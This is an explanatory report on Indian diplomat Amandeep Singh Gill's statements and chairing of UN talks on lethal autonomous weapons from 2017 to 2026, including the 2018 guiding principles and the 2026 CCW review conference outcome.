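# Amandeep Singh Gill on autonomous weapons and AI governance, 2017–2026

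## Who is Amandeep Singh Gill, and for whom was he speaking?

Amandeep Singh Gill is an Indian diplomat who trained as an engineer. He has spent much of his career on arms control and, more recently, on the governance of digital technology. In 2017 and 2018 he chaired the first formal United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since 2022 he has been the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, and much of his work in that post concerns artificial intelligence.

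Gill has spoken about autonomous weapons in several jobs, which had different rules about whose opinion he could give. To work out what he himself thinks, readers first need to know which post he held when he spoke.

### Career

Gill earned a Bachelor of Technology in electronics and electrical communications at Panjab University in Chandigarh and joined India's diplomatic service in 1992, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology*. He served in Tehran and Colombo and worked on disarmament, strategic technologies and international security. He also took part in discussions on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and on India's civil nuclear agreements with other countries, according to The Verge's interview with him, *Inside the United Nations’ effort to regulate autonomous killer robots* (2018).

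From 2013 to 2016 he headed the Disarmament and International Security Affairs Division of India's foreign ministry, a post listed in the World Economic Forum's profile *Amandeep Singh Gill*. So he was in that job in New Delhi when states held their first, informal talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

Gill's doctorate, from King's College London, is about "nuclear learning in multilateral forums", or how states learn about nuclear matters in international bodies. He developed this theme in a book on the Nuclear Security Summits, the leaders' meetings on nuclear terrorism, where he proposed a way of assessing such learning and drew lessons for the design of other forums. He uses the same vocabulary in his work on weapons. In his introduction to a collection of expert papers on autonomous weapons, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), he wrote that diplomats, soldiers,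 technologists, lawyers and ethicists should pool their insights to help policymakers "better visualize pathways for policy learning".

By then he was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva. The United Nations dates that posting to 2016–2018, while the World Economic Forum dates it to 2017–2018. As ambassador, he chaired the weapons talks and helped set up a national task force on AI for India's economy.

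On 12 July 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres launched a panel of 20 people, led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, to advise on international cooperation over digital technology. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018) lists Gill and Jovan Kurbalija of Serbia as the two executive directors of the panel's secretariat. The panel delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019 (dates from the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*).

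Gill left the secretariat that August. He then taught at the Geneva Graduate Institute and ran the International Digital Health and AI Research Collaborative (I-DAIR), which is based there and promotes responsible AI research for health. In June 2022 Guterres made him technology envoy, with the rank of Under-Secretary-General and a seat in the senior leadership team, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Secretary-General Appoints Professor Amandeep Singh Gill as his Envoy on Technology* (2022). The post became Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies in January 2025, and its work now includes supporting a UN scientific panel on AI.

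### The treaty and the veto

The weapons talks that Gill chaired were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty that states negotiated in 1979 and 1980. It entered into force in 1983. The main text contains general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, which states can add as new weapons appear. Gill called this a "modular design" in an article in the United Nations magazine, the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2018).

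The five protocols so far deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The laser protocol matters most to the argument over autonomous weapons, because states outlawed blinding lasers before anyone had fully developed them. When France and Germany argued in 2017 that it was too early to prohibit weapons that did not yet exist, critics could cite the laser ban as a precedent. Angela Kane, a former head of UN disarmament affairs, described the exchange in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) and reported that the Franco-German argument looked hollow.

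CCW members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision or a mandate, while the UN General Assembly decides by majority. Kane thought this difference was a large part of the CCW's appeal. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, warned about autonomous weapons in a report to the Human Rights Council. Kane, then in office, pressed governments to move the matter from the Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, where sixteen countries supported taking it up under the CCW.

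Gill gave a more positive account of the choice in the *UN Chronicle*. He wrote that the CCW balances humanitarian principles against military necessity, which gave states with very different views room to start talking. It is also part of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which attracted those who feared that autonomous weapons would undermine that law. And every country with established or emerging AI capabilities had joined it, including the United States, China, Russia, Israel and India. He did not list the veto as an attraction, but the two accounts are compatible, since military powers will agree to attend a forum where they cannot be outvoted.

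Three informal meetings followed. The first, in 2014 under a French chair, lasted four days and showed that few governments had a national policy on the subject. Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the second and third, in 2015 and 2016. By the third, 94 states were taking part and 14 of them wanted a pre-emptive ban, while the United States and Israel pointed to possible benefits such as greater precision and fewer civilian deaths.

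That meeting recommended a formal body, and in December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite the group's name, its meetings are open to all interested states, UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and registered non-governmental organisations, as Stop Killer Robots (2018), the coalition that campaigns for a ban, explained in a report on the talks.

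Gill became chair partly because he was Indian. The non-aligned countries argued that after two Western European chairs it was their turn, and the job passed to India. The group's first session had to be cancelled because some states had not paid their dues, so the group did not meet until November 2017.

Decisions required consensus, so any one state could block a treaty, which limited what a chair could achieve. By the summer of 2018, 26 states wanted a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, but France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had rejected any move to negotiate new law, according to Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force* (2018).

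Eight years later, more states supported binding rules, but decisions still required consensus. In November 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of supporters at 98. But Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of that month's review conference, Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain open.

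### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The most widely used kind of definition is based on function. Neil Davison of the ICRC, writing in the 2017 UNODA collection, counted any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes damaging or destroying it. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors and software do the targeting.

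When The Verge asked Gill what a "killer robot" was, he gave the example of C-RAM (Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar), a defensive system that the United States deployed in Iraq. He said C-RAM responds to incoming fire autonomously, though with "a degree of human control", and delegates in Geneva had discussed how meaningful that control was.

C-RAM appears to be an autonomous weapon under Davison's definition, and he listed rocket defences among the existing systems it covers. C-RAM shoots at incoming munitions, but Davison worried more about a weapon that roams a wide area for a long time, unsupervised and out of contact, looking for something to attack. The commander who launches it does not know exactly where or when it will strike, and so may be unable to judge whether civilians will be nearby or whether the harm to them would be excessive. Both weapons meet the definition, but they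 differ in where they operate, for how long, against what, and whether anyone can intervene. Most of these differences are matters of degree.

Other ways of defining autonomous weapons also have problems. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that a definition naming particular technologies would go out of date very quickly. The witness preferred a functional definition and accepted that it would include air defences on warships, protection systems on tanks and even, in a rudimentary way, landmines. Defining the weapons by their use of AI does not help either. UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, the disarmament office's current guide, notes that a weapon can work autonomously by following preset rules, without any AI.

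A third approach is to ask how much control a person keeps. Many delegations spoke of "meaningful human control", while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". This shifts the dispute to what "meaningful" or "appropriate" means, which may be more useful to argue about.

The 2016 meeting generally agreed that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. A year later Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, wrote in the foreword to the UNODA collection that no technical barrier prevented their deployment, and that autonomous systems were already operating in limited settings such as the open sea. In 2018 Gill told The Verge that the question was still unsettled. They disagreed less about what weapons armies had than about which ones counted as autonomous. A ban based on a broad definition would take away weapons that armed forces already rely on, while one based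 on a narrow definition would resemble the laser protocol and forbid something that no state admits to having.

In an article for the United Nations magazine, Gill counted it as progress that the 2018 talks had turned delegates away from searching for a technical "bright line" between new and old weapons. Delegates have not agreed on one since. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed the definition of autonomous weapons among the main disagreements after the GGE's September 2025 session.

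### What each office let him say

An ambassador speaks for his government. In the Carnegie Council podcast *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023), Gill explained that diplomats from foreign ministries negotiate at the UN and in theory represent everyone on their country's soil, including private companies. The statements he made for India between 2016 and 2018 are therefore good evidence of Indian policy but poor evidence of his own opinion, because he would have had to make them whether he agreed or not.

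The chair of a consensus body is constrained differently, because he needs every delegation to accept the outcome and has much to lose by taking sides. When The Verge asked about a ban, Gill answered, "As chair, I don't have a view on what option states should take." He could still express views on procedure. His introduction to the UNODA collection carries both his titles, ambassador and chair, but he gave his opinion there explicitly "as Chair of the GGE", and it concerned what the group should study first.

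But procedure can favor some positions over others, because the chair drafts the discussion paper before a session and the summary after it, and influences how fast the group moves. Kane's May 2018 Carnegie Council paper reported that some states found Gill too cautious and felt that his summary did not fully reflect their statements. The consensus rule explains some of that caution, since any chair would have needed both the United States and Russia to agree, so not all of it can be attributed to India's preferences or his own. Kane thought the rule did not explain all of it, because Biontino had worked under the same rule and had been more active, although Biontino was running informal meetings, where less was at stake.

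In the second half of 2018, Gill held two posts at once. UN News' *It's high time tech community tackled digital challenge together* (2018) reports him speaking in July as executive director of the digital panel's secretariat. In late August he again chaired the GGE, for its last session of the year. Stop Killer Robots stated both roles in its August briefing and still called him India's ambassador. The Verge, the same month, called him a former ambassador and said he was "slated" to take up the panel job. It is therefore unclear whether he still represented India when the group agreed its guiding principles that month.

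The overlap was somewhat awkward because the Secretary-General, who had set up the panel, had offered in May to support states in drawing up "legally binding arrangements" to keep humans in control of the use of force. Gill, as chair, could not favour that option over any other. Formally, the conflict was slight, since the panel dealt with digital cooperation and its members served in a personal capacity.

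From August 2019 to mid-2022 he was a professor and the head of a research body, and spoke for neither a delegation nor the Secretary-General. If he ever spoke freely about weapons, it was most likely in these years.

As an envoy, Gill serves the Secretary-General, and Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, including their own. He can explain and promote the Secretary-General's positions but can't easily contradict them. When asked on the 2023 Carnegie Council podcast about progress towards binding rules on autonomous weapons, he began with what Guterres had said and only then added, with an "I believe", that time was short. When the conversation turned to Russia's conduct in Ukraine, he replied that military and security issues were "no longer my remit". The limits of his job may explain some of what he has left unsaid about weapons since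 2022.

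## What did Gill say and do about autonomous weapons as chair?

As chair, Gill warned that people might lose control of warfare to machines. He was also wary of alarm about "killer robots", and he wanted states to study the technology before they argued about rules.

### His statements, 2017–2018

On 9 October 2017, five weeks before the group first met, Gill told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the group needed a continued mandate, enough money and the participation of all stakeholders. He was giving India's statement but said he was also speaking as chair, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach at the UN in New York*. Later that month, India's delegation repeated his sentence about the mandate and the money word for word in a statement published by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN.

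He said more about the weapons themselves in November, in his introduction to the collection of expert papers from UNODA (2017). He wrote that every technological revolution since gunpowder had created new problems for arms control, but that "the prospect of losing human control" over the waging of war might be different. He called that control historically imperfect and unwise. He then discussed what the same technology could do for medicine, education, transport and farming.

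He also proposed that the group first find out what the technology could do and how armed forces were applying it, and agree on what phrases such as "meaningful human control" meant. It would explore policy options "in the next stage".

When the first session ended on 17 November, Gill answered critics who thought the talks were too slow. "The robots are not taking over the world," he told reporters, according to AFP's *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017). He warned against "emotionalising or dramatising" the issue and thought it unwise to rush. At a side event during the session, campaigners had shown *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones hunt people down. The film spread very quickly online.

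His remark about robots is consistent with the introduction, since the remark described the present and the introduction a possible future. But it was a weak answer to his critics. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, told AFP that armed forces and defence companies were investing heavily in autonomous weapons, and was not claiming that robots were taking over.

In an August 2018 interview with The Verge, Gill again objected to images of Terminators and rampaging drones, and suggested thinking about "the loss of human control" instead. He meant that civilian or military systems could act too independently for people to supervise them easily. Hackers might take over a self-driving car, for example, or corrupt its training data. In war, commanders who lost control of a weapon might hit their own troops or accidentally start a conflict between states.

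When the interviewer then asked about the public's fear, Gill said that "making policy out of fear is not a good idea", but also that it would not help to be "cavalier about the risk".

As chair, Gill took no view on a ban, but he said that governments' chances of success would be "not that great" if they relied on international treaties alone and ignored national rules and what industry was doing. Supporters of a ban could agree with that, because a treaty does not prevent states and companies from adopting rules of their own.

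### Did he warn against stigmatizing the technology?

There is little evidence that Gill cautioned against stigmatizing the technology, in the sense of treating it as wrong in itself, though these remarks might suggest that he did. In his December 2018 article for the United Nations magazine, he gave "the industry fear of being stigmatized" as one reason it was hard to bring technology companies into the talks. He did not add that states should avoid stigmatizing anything. The word does not appear in his 2017 introduction, in the Verge interview or in AFP's account of his remarks to reporters.

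India's government gave the same warning in later years. Ray (2024), in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, said that emerging technologies could reduce poverty, particularly in developing countries, and that states should avoid stigmatizing them. The government went further in its working paper *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), where it argued that technology is "value-neutral" and that rules should cover a weapon's use and effects but not the technology inside it.

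Three Indian statements from around Gill's time as chair do not contain the warning. In April 2015 his predecessor in Geneva, Varma, advised states "not to jump to definitive conclusions" and did not want arms control to widen the technology gap between countries (Varma, 2015, *Statement by PR to CD at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*). The October 2017 statement dealt mostly with procedure and other weapons. A year later Tewari praised the group's consensus report (Tewari, 2018, *Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*). The list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) shows that India also spoke separately from the chair at the November 2017 session, where its delegate may have raised the point.

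Gill worried that fear would spoil the discussion, while his government, India's, had a related concern that stigma would keep developing countries from getting useful technology. The two concerns are closest in one of the guiding principles the group agreed on in 2018, that talks on weapons should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. But that text was the whole group's, so it is not good evidence of what Gill personally believed.

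Campaigners thought the worry was misplaced. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding member of the campaign, told the group in April 2018 that a ban would not harm socially beneficial robotics or AI, and would direct more money and specialists towards them (ICRAC, 2018). The CCW's laser protocol gives this argument some support, since it bans only lasers designed to blind people. AI is harder to divide this way, because soldiers and civilians use much of the same software, such as programs that recognize objects. A ban would therefore have to apply to weapons and how armies use them, rather than to their components.

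India's 2025 position is compatible with a narrow ban of that kind. India supports prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. This prohibition would add little, because using such weapons would break the law anyway.

### How he ran the talks

Gill believed that arms control experts had a "mindset" problem, as he put it in the United Nations magazine, because they were used to thinking of weapons as physical objects. He spent much of the first session on education. He circulated a "food for thought" paper beforehand, and the programme included four panels of outside experts. Among them were an employee of Google DeepMind, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, and military officers from France, Britain and the United States. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden told delegates that there was no such thing as an ethical robot and that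 responsibility must always lie with humans, according to The Wire's *Amidst Calls for a Ban, India Leads the Debate*.

At the end of the week the group adopted a short set of conclusions, chiefly that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that the CCW is the right place to discuss them. Gill put the disagreements in a separate chair's summary, for which he alone was responsible. He later called this a "practical device" for recording a range of views without holding up the conclusions, which needed consensus.

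The disadvantage of the summaries was that they did not show how many states held each view. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, reported from the November session that most states considered a legally binding instrument the best option. In the *Chair's summary of the discussion* (United Nations, 2018) for the April session, Gill wrote that "some delegations" found existing law sufficient and "other delegations" wanted new binding rules, without naming or counting either side. The numbers make no formal difference in a consensus body, but they would have helped treaty supporters put pressure on the states that were holding out.

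For 2018 the group had an agenda in four parts: how to characterize the weapons, what part humans should play in using force, what military uses the technology might have, and what to do about it all. To guide the second part, Gill drew a diagram that delegates came to call the "sunrise slide". It showed the points at which people can exercise control over a weapon during its life. By August there were six:

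- political direction before development starts
- research and development
- testing, evaluation and certification
- deployment, training, and command and control
- use, including the ability to abort
- assessment after use

The diagram helped delegates get past an argument about whether a human must be "in the loop" when a weapon fires. Someone who cannot intervene at that moment may still have set the weapon's limits or decided where to send it. But a government can use this reasoning to justify very little control during an attack. In its 2025 paper, India called human judgement essential but added that it could take "various forms" at different stages of a weapon's life.

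The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes delegates' discussion of a real weapon that raises this problem, an anti-tank artillery round in service for fifteen years. The round releases two smaller munitions. Each one scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attacks if it detects a target, and otherwise destroys itself. A person chooses the target area but cannot stop the attack once the munitions are released. The round had passed legal reviews in two countries, and the presenter argued that its precision made it less destructive than an ordinary explosive warhead. So people had exercised control over the round at several points on Gill's diagram, but had none at the moment of attack.

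Gill also tried to keep delegates from getting stuck on vocabulary. He put their competing terms into a table with four verbs (such as "ensuring"), six qualifiers (such as "meaningful" or "appropriate") and eight nouns (such as "control" or "judgment"), which delegates could combine into 192 phrases. This let them keep talking without choosing between the American wording and anyone else's, though they would still have to choose if they wanted a rule.

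### What the guiding principles settled

At the end of August 2018 the group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". In shortened form, they are:

1. International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones.
2. Humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
3. States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, including through a responsible human chain of command.
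4. States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon.
5. States that develop or buy such weapons should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists will acquire them.
6. Developers should assess and reduce risks throughout design, testing and deployment.
7. States should consider how the technology could help them to comply with the law.
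8. Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
9. Talks and policies under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
10. The CCW is an appropriate framework for dealing with the issue.

The first three are the most important because they rule out the defence that the machine was to blame. But states had already accepted much of this. In the 2017 UNODA collection, Neil Davison of the Red Cross called it "undisputed" that states must use autonomous weapons in accordance with humanitarian law. Gill called the 2017 conclusion on humanitarian law an "important early assurance" that did not settle whether further rules were needed.

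None of the ten principles requires a person to control the selection of targets. The second is about human responsibility, a weaker requirement, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. Elsewhere in the agreed part of the United Nations report, states accepted only that responsibility "could extend to" intervening in a weapon's operation, where possible or feasible. The group did not make human control a principle, although Gill wrote in the attached summary that delegations generally saw it as a core concept, while some had difficulties with it.

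States also left the definition of the weapons open, and they agreed the principles "without prejudice" to the result of future discussions. On what to do next, they listed four options without choosing one:

| Option | What its supporters proposed |
|---|---|
| A binding instrument | Prohibitions and regulations; Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted a mandate to negotiate "meaningful human control" over critical functions |
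| A political declaration | A non-binding statement that human control is necessary and humans are accountable, with some transparency and technology review |
| More work on existing law | Further discussion of how humans and machines interact, and shared practice on legal reviews of new weapons |
| No further legal measures | Humanitarian law already applies in full |

The group noted that these options were not necessarily mutually exclusive, and some governments saw a declaration as a step towards a treaty. It recommended another ten days of talks in 2019 on the existing terms. Germany had proposed a smaller change than the three treaty supporters, asking only that the group focus on agreeing options for an "Outcome Document", but the recommendation did not include its wording either.

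### The dispute over pace

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed Gill's appointment in December 2016, when 19 states supported a ban (*Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban*). By November 2017, 22 states did. At that month's annual meeting of CCW states, the campaign thanked him for how he had chaired the first session and for engaging with campaigners (*Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, 2017).

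Campaigners were much less happy with the process. They had asked for at least four weeks of talks in 2018 to prepare for a new protocol, but states agreed to two. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018) records that they had called 2017 a "lost year" and criticized states for renewing the old mandate. After that criticism, Gill and three other CCW officeholders announced that the first session of 2018 would move from April to February, but the group met in April after all. By August, campaigners wanted states to start negotiating a ban treaty without delay, according to the Campaign's *Sixth International Meeting on Killer Robots Opens at UN Geneva* (2018).

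Gill was not to blame for most of the lost time. States themselves had scheduled only ten days of talks in 2017, according to the meeting's final document (United Nations, 2017), and then lost half of them because of the unpaid dues. Pakistan's ambassador, Farukh Amil, told the UN disarmament committee that arrears had also nearly forced states to postpone the 2016 review conference (United Nations, *First Committee 17th meeting*, 2017). Few governments argued for more than two weeks of talks in 2018, which campaigners attributed mainly to concerns about cost.

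Gill could not have produced a treaty under the consensus rule. In April 2018, five states, including the United States and Russia, rejected negotiations on new law, and about two dozen others, mostly European, saw no need for it yet, Stop Killer Robots reported. The obstacle has remained under a different chair. In March 2026, 128 states meeting under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch were still discussing whether to agree on a non-binding text, according to ThePrint.

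Gill had some influence over how the group spent its time. At the April 2018 session, it discussed policy options last, for one day out of five, after spending two days on how to characterize the weapons. Gill had proposed this order in 2017, with facts and terms first and policy later. This order suited states that wanted no new rules, because they could keep asking for more study. He could have scheduled the options earlier or written a summary showing how much support each one had. Either would have made the opponents of a treaty more conspicuous, at some risk to the consensus on the principles.

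His caution also matched Indian policy. The Wire, whose writer attended the November 2017 session as an independent observer, described India's position as "wait-and-watch". Both Varma's 2015 advice and Gill's remark about not rushing fit that description, so it is unclear from Gill's conduct as chair how much of the caution was his own.

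## What has Gill said about autonomous weapons since 2018?

Since he stopped chairing the weapons talks, Gill has called for them to move faster and has said weapons that kill without any human involvement "should be avoided". But he attributes the call for a ban to the Secretary-General.

António Guterres has taken a much firmer position than Gill could as chair. In his *New Agenda for Peace*, a policy paper from July 2023, he asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, says the treaty would ban lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight. In May 2025 he told a meeting in New York that international law should prohibit machines that can take lives without human control, and called such weapons "morally repugnant", according to UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025).

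Governments did not adopt that goal. UNRIC notes that at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, they agreed only to keep working towards an "instrument" and left open what kind it would be. Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed text, including a voluntary one.

Gill's first UN job was with the digital cooperation panel, which he co-led according to a short biography, Boston Global Forum's *Amandeep Gill*. In its 2019 report, the panel recommended that people not delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. This was part of a recommendation on autonomous systems in general, in which the panel also asked for systems whose decisions people could explain and for humans to be accountable for their use. Gill ran the secretariat, so he probably helped word the recommendation, but it was the panel's and is weak evidence of his own opinion.

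### His case for starting with principles

On the Carnegie Council podcast in February 2023, a few months before Guterres set the 2026 deadline, Gill looked back at the weapons talks. One of the hosts, Wendell Wallach, who had testified as an expert at the first informal meeting in 2014, asked whether the guiding principles that states agreed on in 2018 had been effective.

Gill defended the shared principles partly as a starting point: "you get what you can and then you build on top of that." He argued that going straight to a treaty would have taken a long time while the technology moved on. States might have failed to reach consensus, or might have agreed only on a common denominator that was "not that meaningful". He thought shared principles could sooner influence how people develop the technology.

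Gill's argument in the podcast was about whether voluntary norms or treaties should come first, not against binding law. When he became envoy in July 2022, he said in Swissinfo's *‘If we stick to our traditional methods, technology outpaces policy’* that governments needed a mix of "soft and hard norms", meaning voluntary recommendations as well as treaties.

But his point about common denominators applies to the principles too, because the same states adopted them under the same consensus rule. The group finished them within a year of its first session, faster than states would have agreed on a treaty. Their effect is harder to establish. Gill cited a review he had taken part in at the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, a couple of years after states adopted the principles. It looked at how armed forces were developing autonomous weapons and found references to the principles. "At least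 they are being referenced, downloaded, and looked at," he said. That suggests that officials knew about the principles, but not that any army had built or used a weapon differently because of them.

Gill also admitted that nobody checks whether states follow the principles. The closest thing to a check is a weapons review, in which a government examines whether a new weapon would be lawful, but he said only some countries conduct them. He compared this with medicine, where national regulators approve products. An algorithm that keeps learning after approval may perform differently, so someone has to decide when it needs a new certificate. Weapons that learn raise the same problem, and armed forces have reasons to keep their data and software secret.

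As a remedy, Gill proposed a forum where states could tell each other how they were applying the principles and what had gone wrong. His example was permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. According to Gill, one side in the Cold War deliberately leaked the technology to the other because it benefited everyone. This is a good argument for sharing safety devices, since each side is safer if the other's weapons don't go off by mistake, but it is less persuasive for limits on autonomy, because an army that accepts them may be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't.

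The other host, Anja Kaspersen, who had worked with Gill as a UN disarmament official, thought verification was the main obstacle to any agreement. In her view, states could agree only on limits they knew how to verify. Wallach had pointed out that a weapon that waits for a human decision and one that doesn't may differ only in some code and a hidden switch. Gill agreed that traditional arms control methods might not work. This is a reason to doubt that a treaty would be effective, but not a reason to prefer principles, since inspectors could not verify compliance with those either.

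### Which opinions were his own

Wallach then asked how states were progressing towards binding rules. Gill said the Secretary-General's view was that machines should not have the power to decide over life and death. Speaking for himself, he said that "time is of the essence" and that the talks needed to produce "actions and outcomes". He worried that autonomous weapons would make it harder to predict how conflicts would escalate, and would spread to armed groups. He did not say that the outcome should be a treaty, although Wallach had asked about one.

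Wallach cited Russia's conduct in Ukraine and asked whether rules could work if a great power praised humanitarian law in meetings and ignored it in war. Gill declined to discuss Russia's conduct, but said that professional armed forces everywhere had an interest in upholding humanitarian law and that it was a sound basis for the weapons talks.

A year and a half later Gill was more openly critical of voluntary commitments. In July 2024 he told TIME magazine that "negotiating hard norms is tough these days", but that if commitments on AI are only voluntary, "the accountability gap increases". He was talking about AI in general, but the same criticism applies to the 2018 principles, which are voluntary.

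### Did he call for a ban on killer robots?

The Indian broadcaster NDTV put "A Ban on All Killer Robots" in the headline of a video interview with Gill as India prepared to host an AI summit in February 2026. The remarks quoted in NDTV's written account, *AI Reshaping Jobs. It Needs Rules, Not Panic*, are more limited than the headline.

Gill argued that the world was not ready for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He said there might be exceptions for "niche applications like lethal autonomous weapons", and noted that Guterres wanted to ban those that could decide to kill with no human involved. NDTV then asked him whether autonomous AI should be allowed to decide who lives or dies on the battlefield. He replied that such weapons "should be avoided", specifying those that decide "on their own, without any human involvement".

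In that answer Gill spoke for himself, and he went further than he ever had as chair, when he declined to take a view on what states should do. But "avoided" is weaker than "prohibited", and he was describing a narrow class of weapons. For example, delegates in 2018 discussed an artillery round that picks out its own targets in an area a soldier has chosen. The round falls outside Gill's description because a human is involved, but it might well fall within Guterres's, which depends on human control, because nobody can stop the attack after launch. A spoken answer may not be worded precisely enough for much analysis of this kind, but Gill did not say that states should ban all killer robots.

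He may have gone further in a speech at ADIPEC, an annual energy conference in Abu Dhabi, in or before 2025. According to SİA's *AI growth could lead to dangerously autonomous weapons, UN official warns*, he said that AI could lead to weapons with unacceptable levels of autonomy and further strain relations among the major powers. He reportedly wanted governments to ensure human oversight of weapons and to hold accountable the military personnel who select targets. The call for accountability assumes that people will select the targets, which none of the 2018 principles requires. But SİA, an Azerbaijani news agency, was paraphrasing a report by TASS, the Russian state agency, so the wording may not be Gill's. The article also describes negotiations on a ban as "ongoing" under the CCW, although its members had not agreed to negotiate one. As in the NDTV interview, Gill attributed the call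 for a ban to Guterres.

In his TIME and NDTV interviews, Gill did not discuss how armed forces use AI to choose targets in Gaza or Ukraine. Both interviews took place before the 2026 war in Iran. Guterres, however, warned in 2025 that recent conflicts had become "testing grounds for AI-powered targeting and autonomy", according to Robotics and Automation News (2025).

Guterres and Gill seem to divide the work this way. In July 2026 Guterres again called for a ban and said that the decision to take a life "must remain forever human", according to Semafor. That month the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others. But UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* quotes Gill there on who should take part in governing AI, which he called "too consequential to be shaped by a few".

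### What became of the talks he chaired

The GGE received a new three-year mandate that ran until September 2026. In December 2025, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft of what an agreement might contain. When the group met on 2 March 2026, over 40 states wanted to start negotiations based on his text. Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the number had grown to over 70 by the end of the week, after a group of African states and others joined them.

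Delegates were still arguing about the same words as in Gill's time. In *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Le Poidevin (2026) reports that the draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" for systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The United States would not accept "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care". Some delegations objected that existing humanitarian law does not mention human control. Pakistan replied that states should instead ask whether the safeguards would meet the challenges of this century. In September the group adopted a report that Løvold, of the pro-treaty organization Lex International, called "heavily watered-down".

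The decision then went to the CCW's review conference in November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year.

According to Løvold's account of the last night, the consensus rule gradually weakened the proposal. The majority first gave up the commitment to a protocol and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate",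 and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

States now have until 2028 to develop this instrument, and any one of them can still stop it from becoming binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but conceded that people could focus on either what it achieved or what it lacked. Guterres will leave office at the end of 2026 without the treaty he asked for.

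### Was it right to start with principles?

Gill was right that a treaty would be hard to get. Russia and the United States, which rejected negotiations in 2018, were still resisting binding rules eight years later, when far more governments supported them. If he, as chair, had insisted on a treaty, the group would probably have ended 2018 without an agreement. The principles at least committed every member to the view that humans remain responsible for using these weapons.

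The second half of his method, building on what states had already agreed, has been much less successful. Many more states now want binding rules, but it is unclear whether the principles contributed to this, and the main opponents have not changed their position. Gill warned in 2023 that people would tire of principles if nobody put them into practice.

Meanwhile, autonomous weapons have begun to kill people. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers after AI identified the targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Castellanos-Jankiewicz also attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to machines of this kind.

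Gill had argued that states should begin with principles because the technology was moving fast. In den Bosch thought its speed was a reason to hurry towards rules, and told Reuters in March that if states waited, "you're too late". Both can be right if states agree on principles quickly and then adopt rules, but the CCW has not taken that second step.

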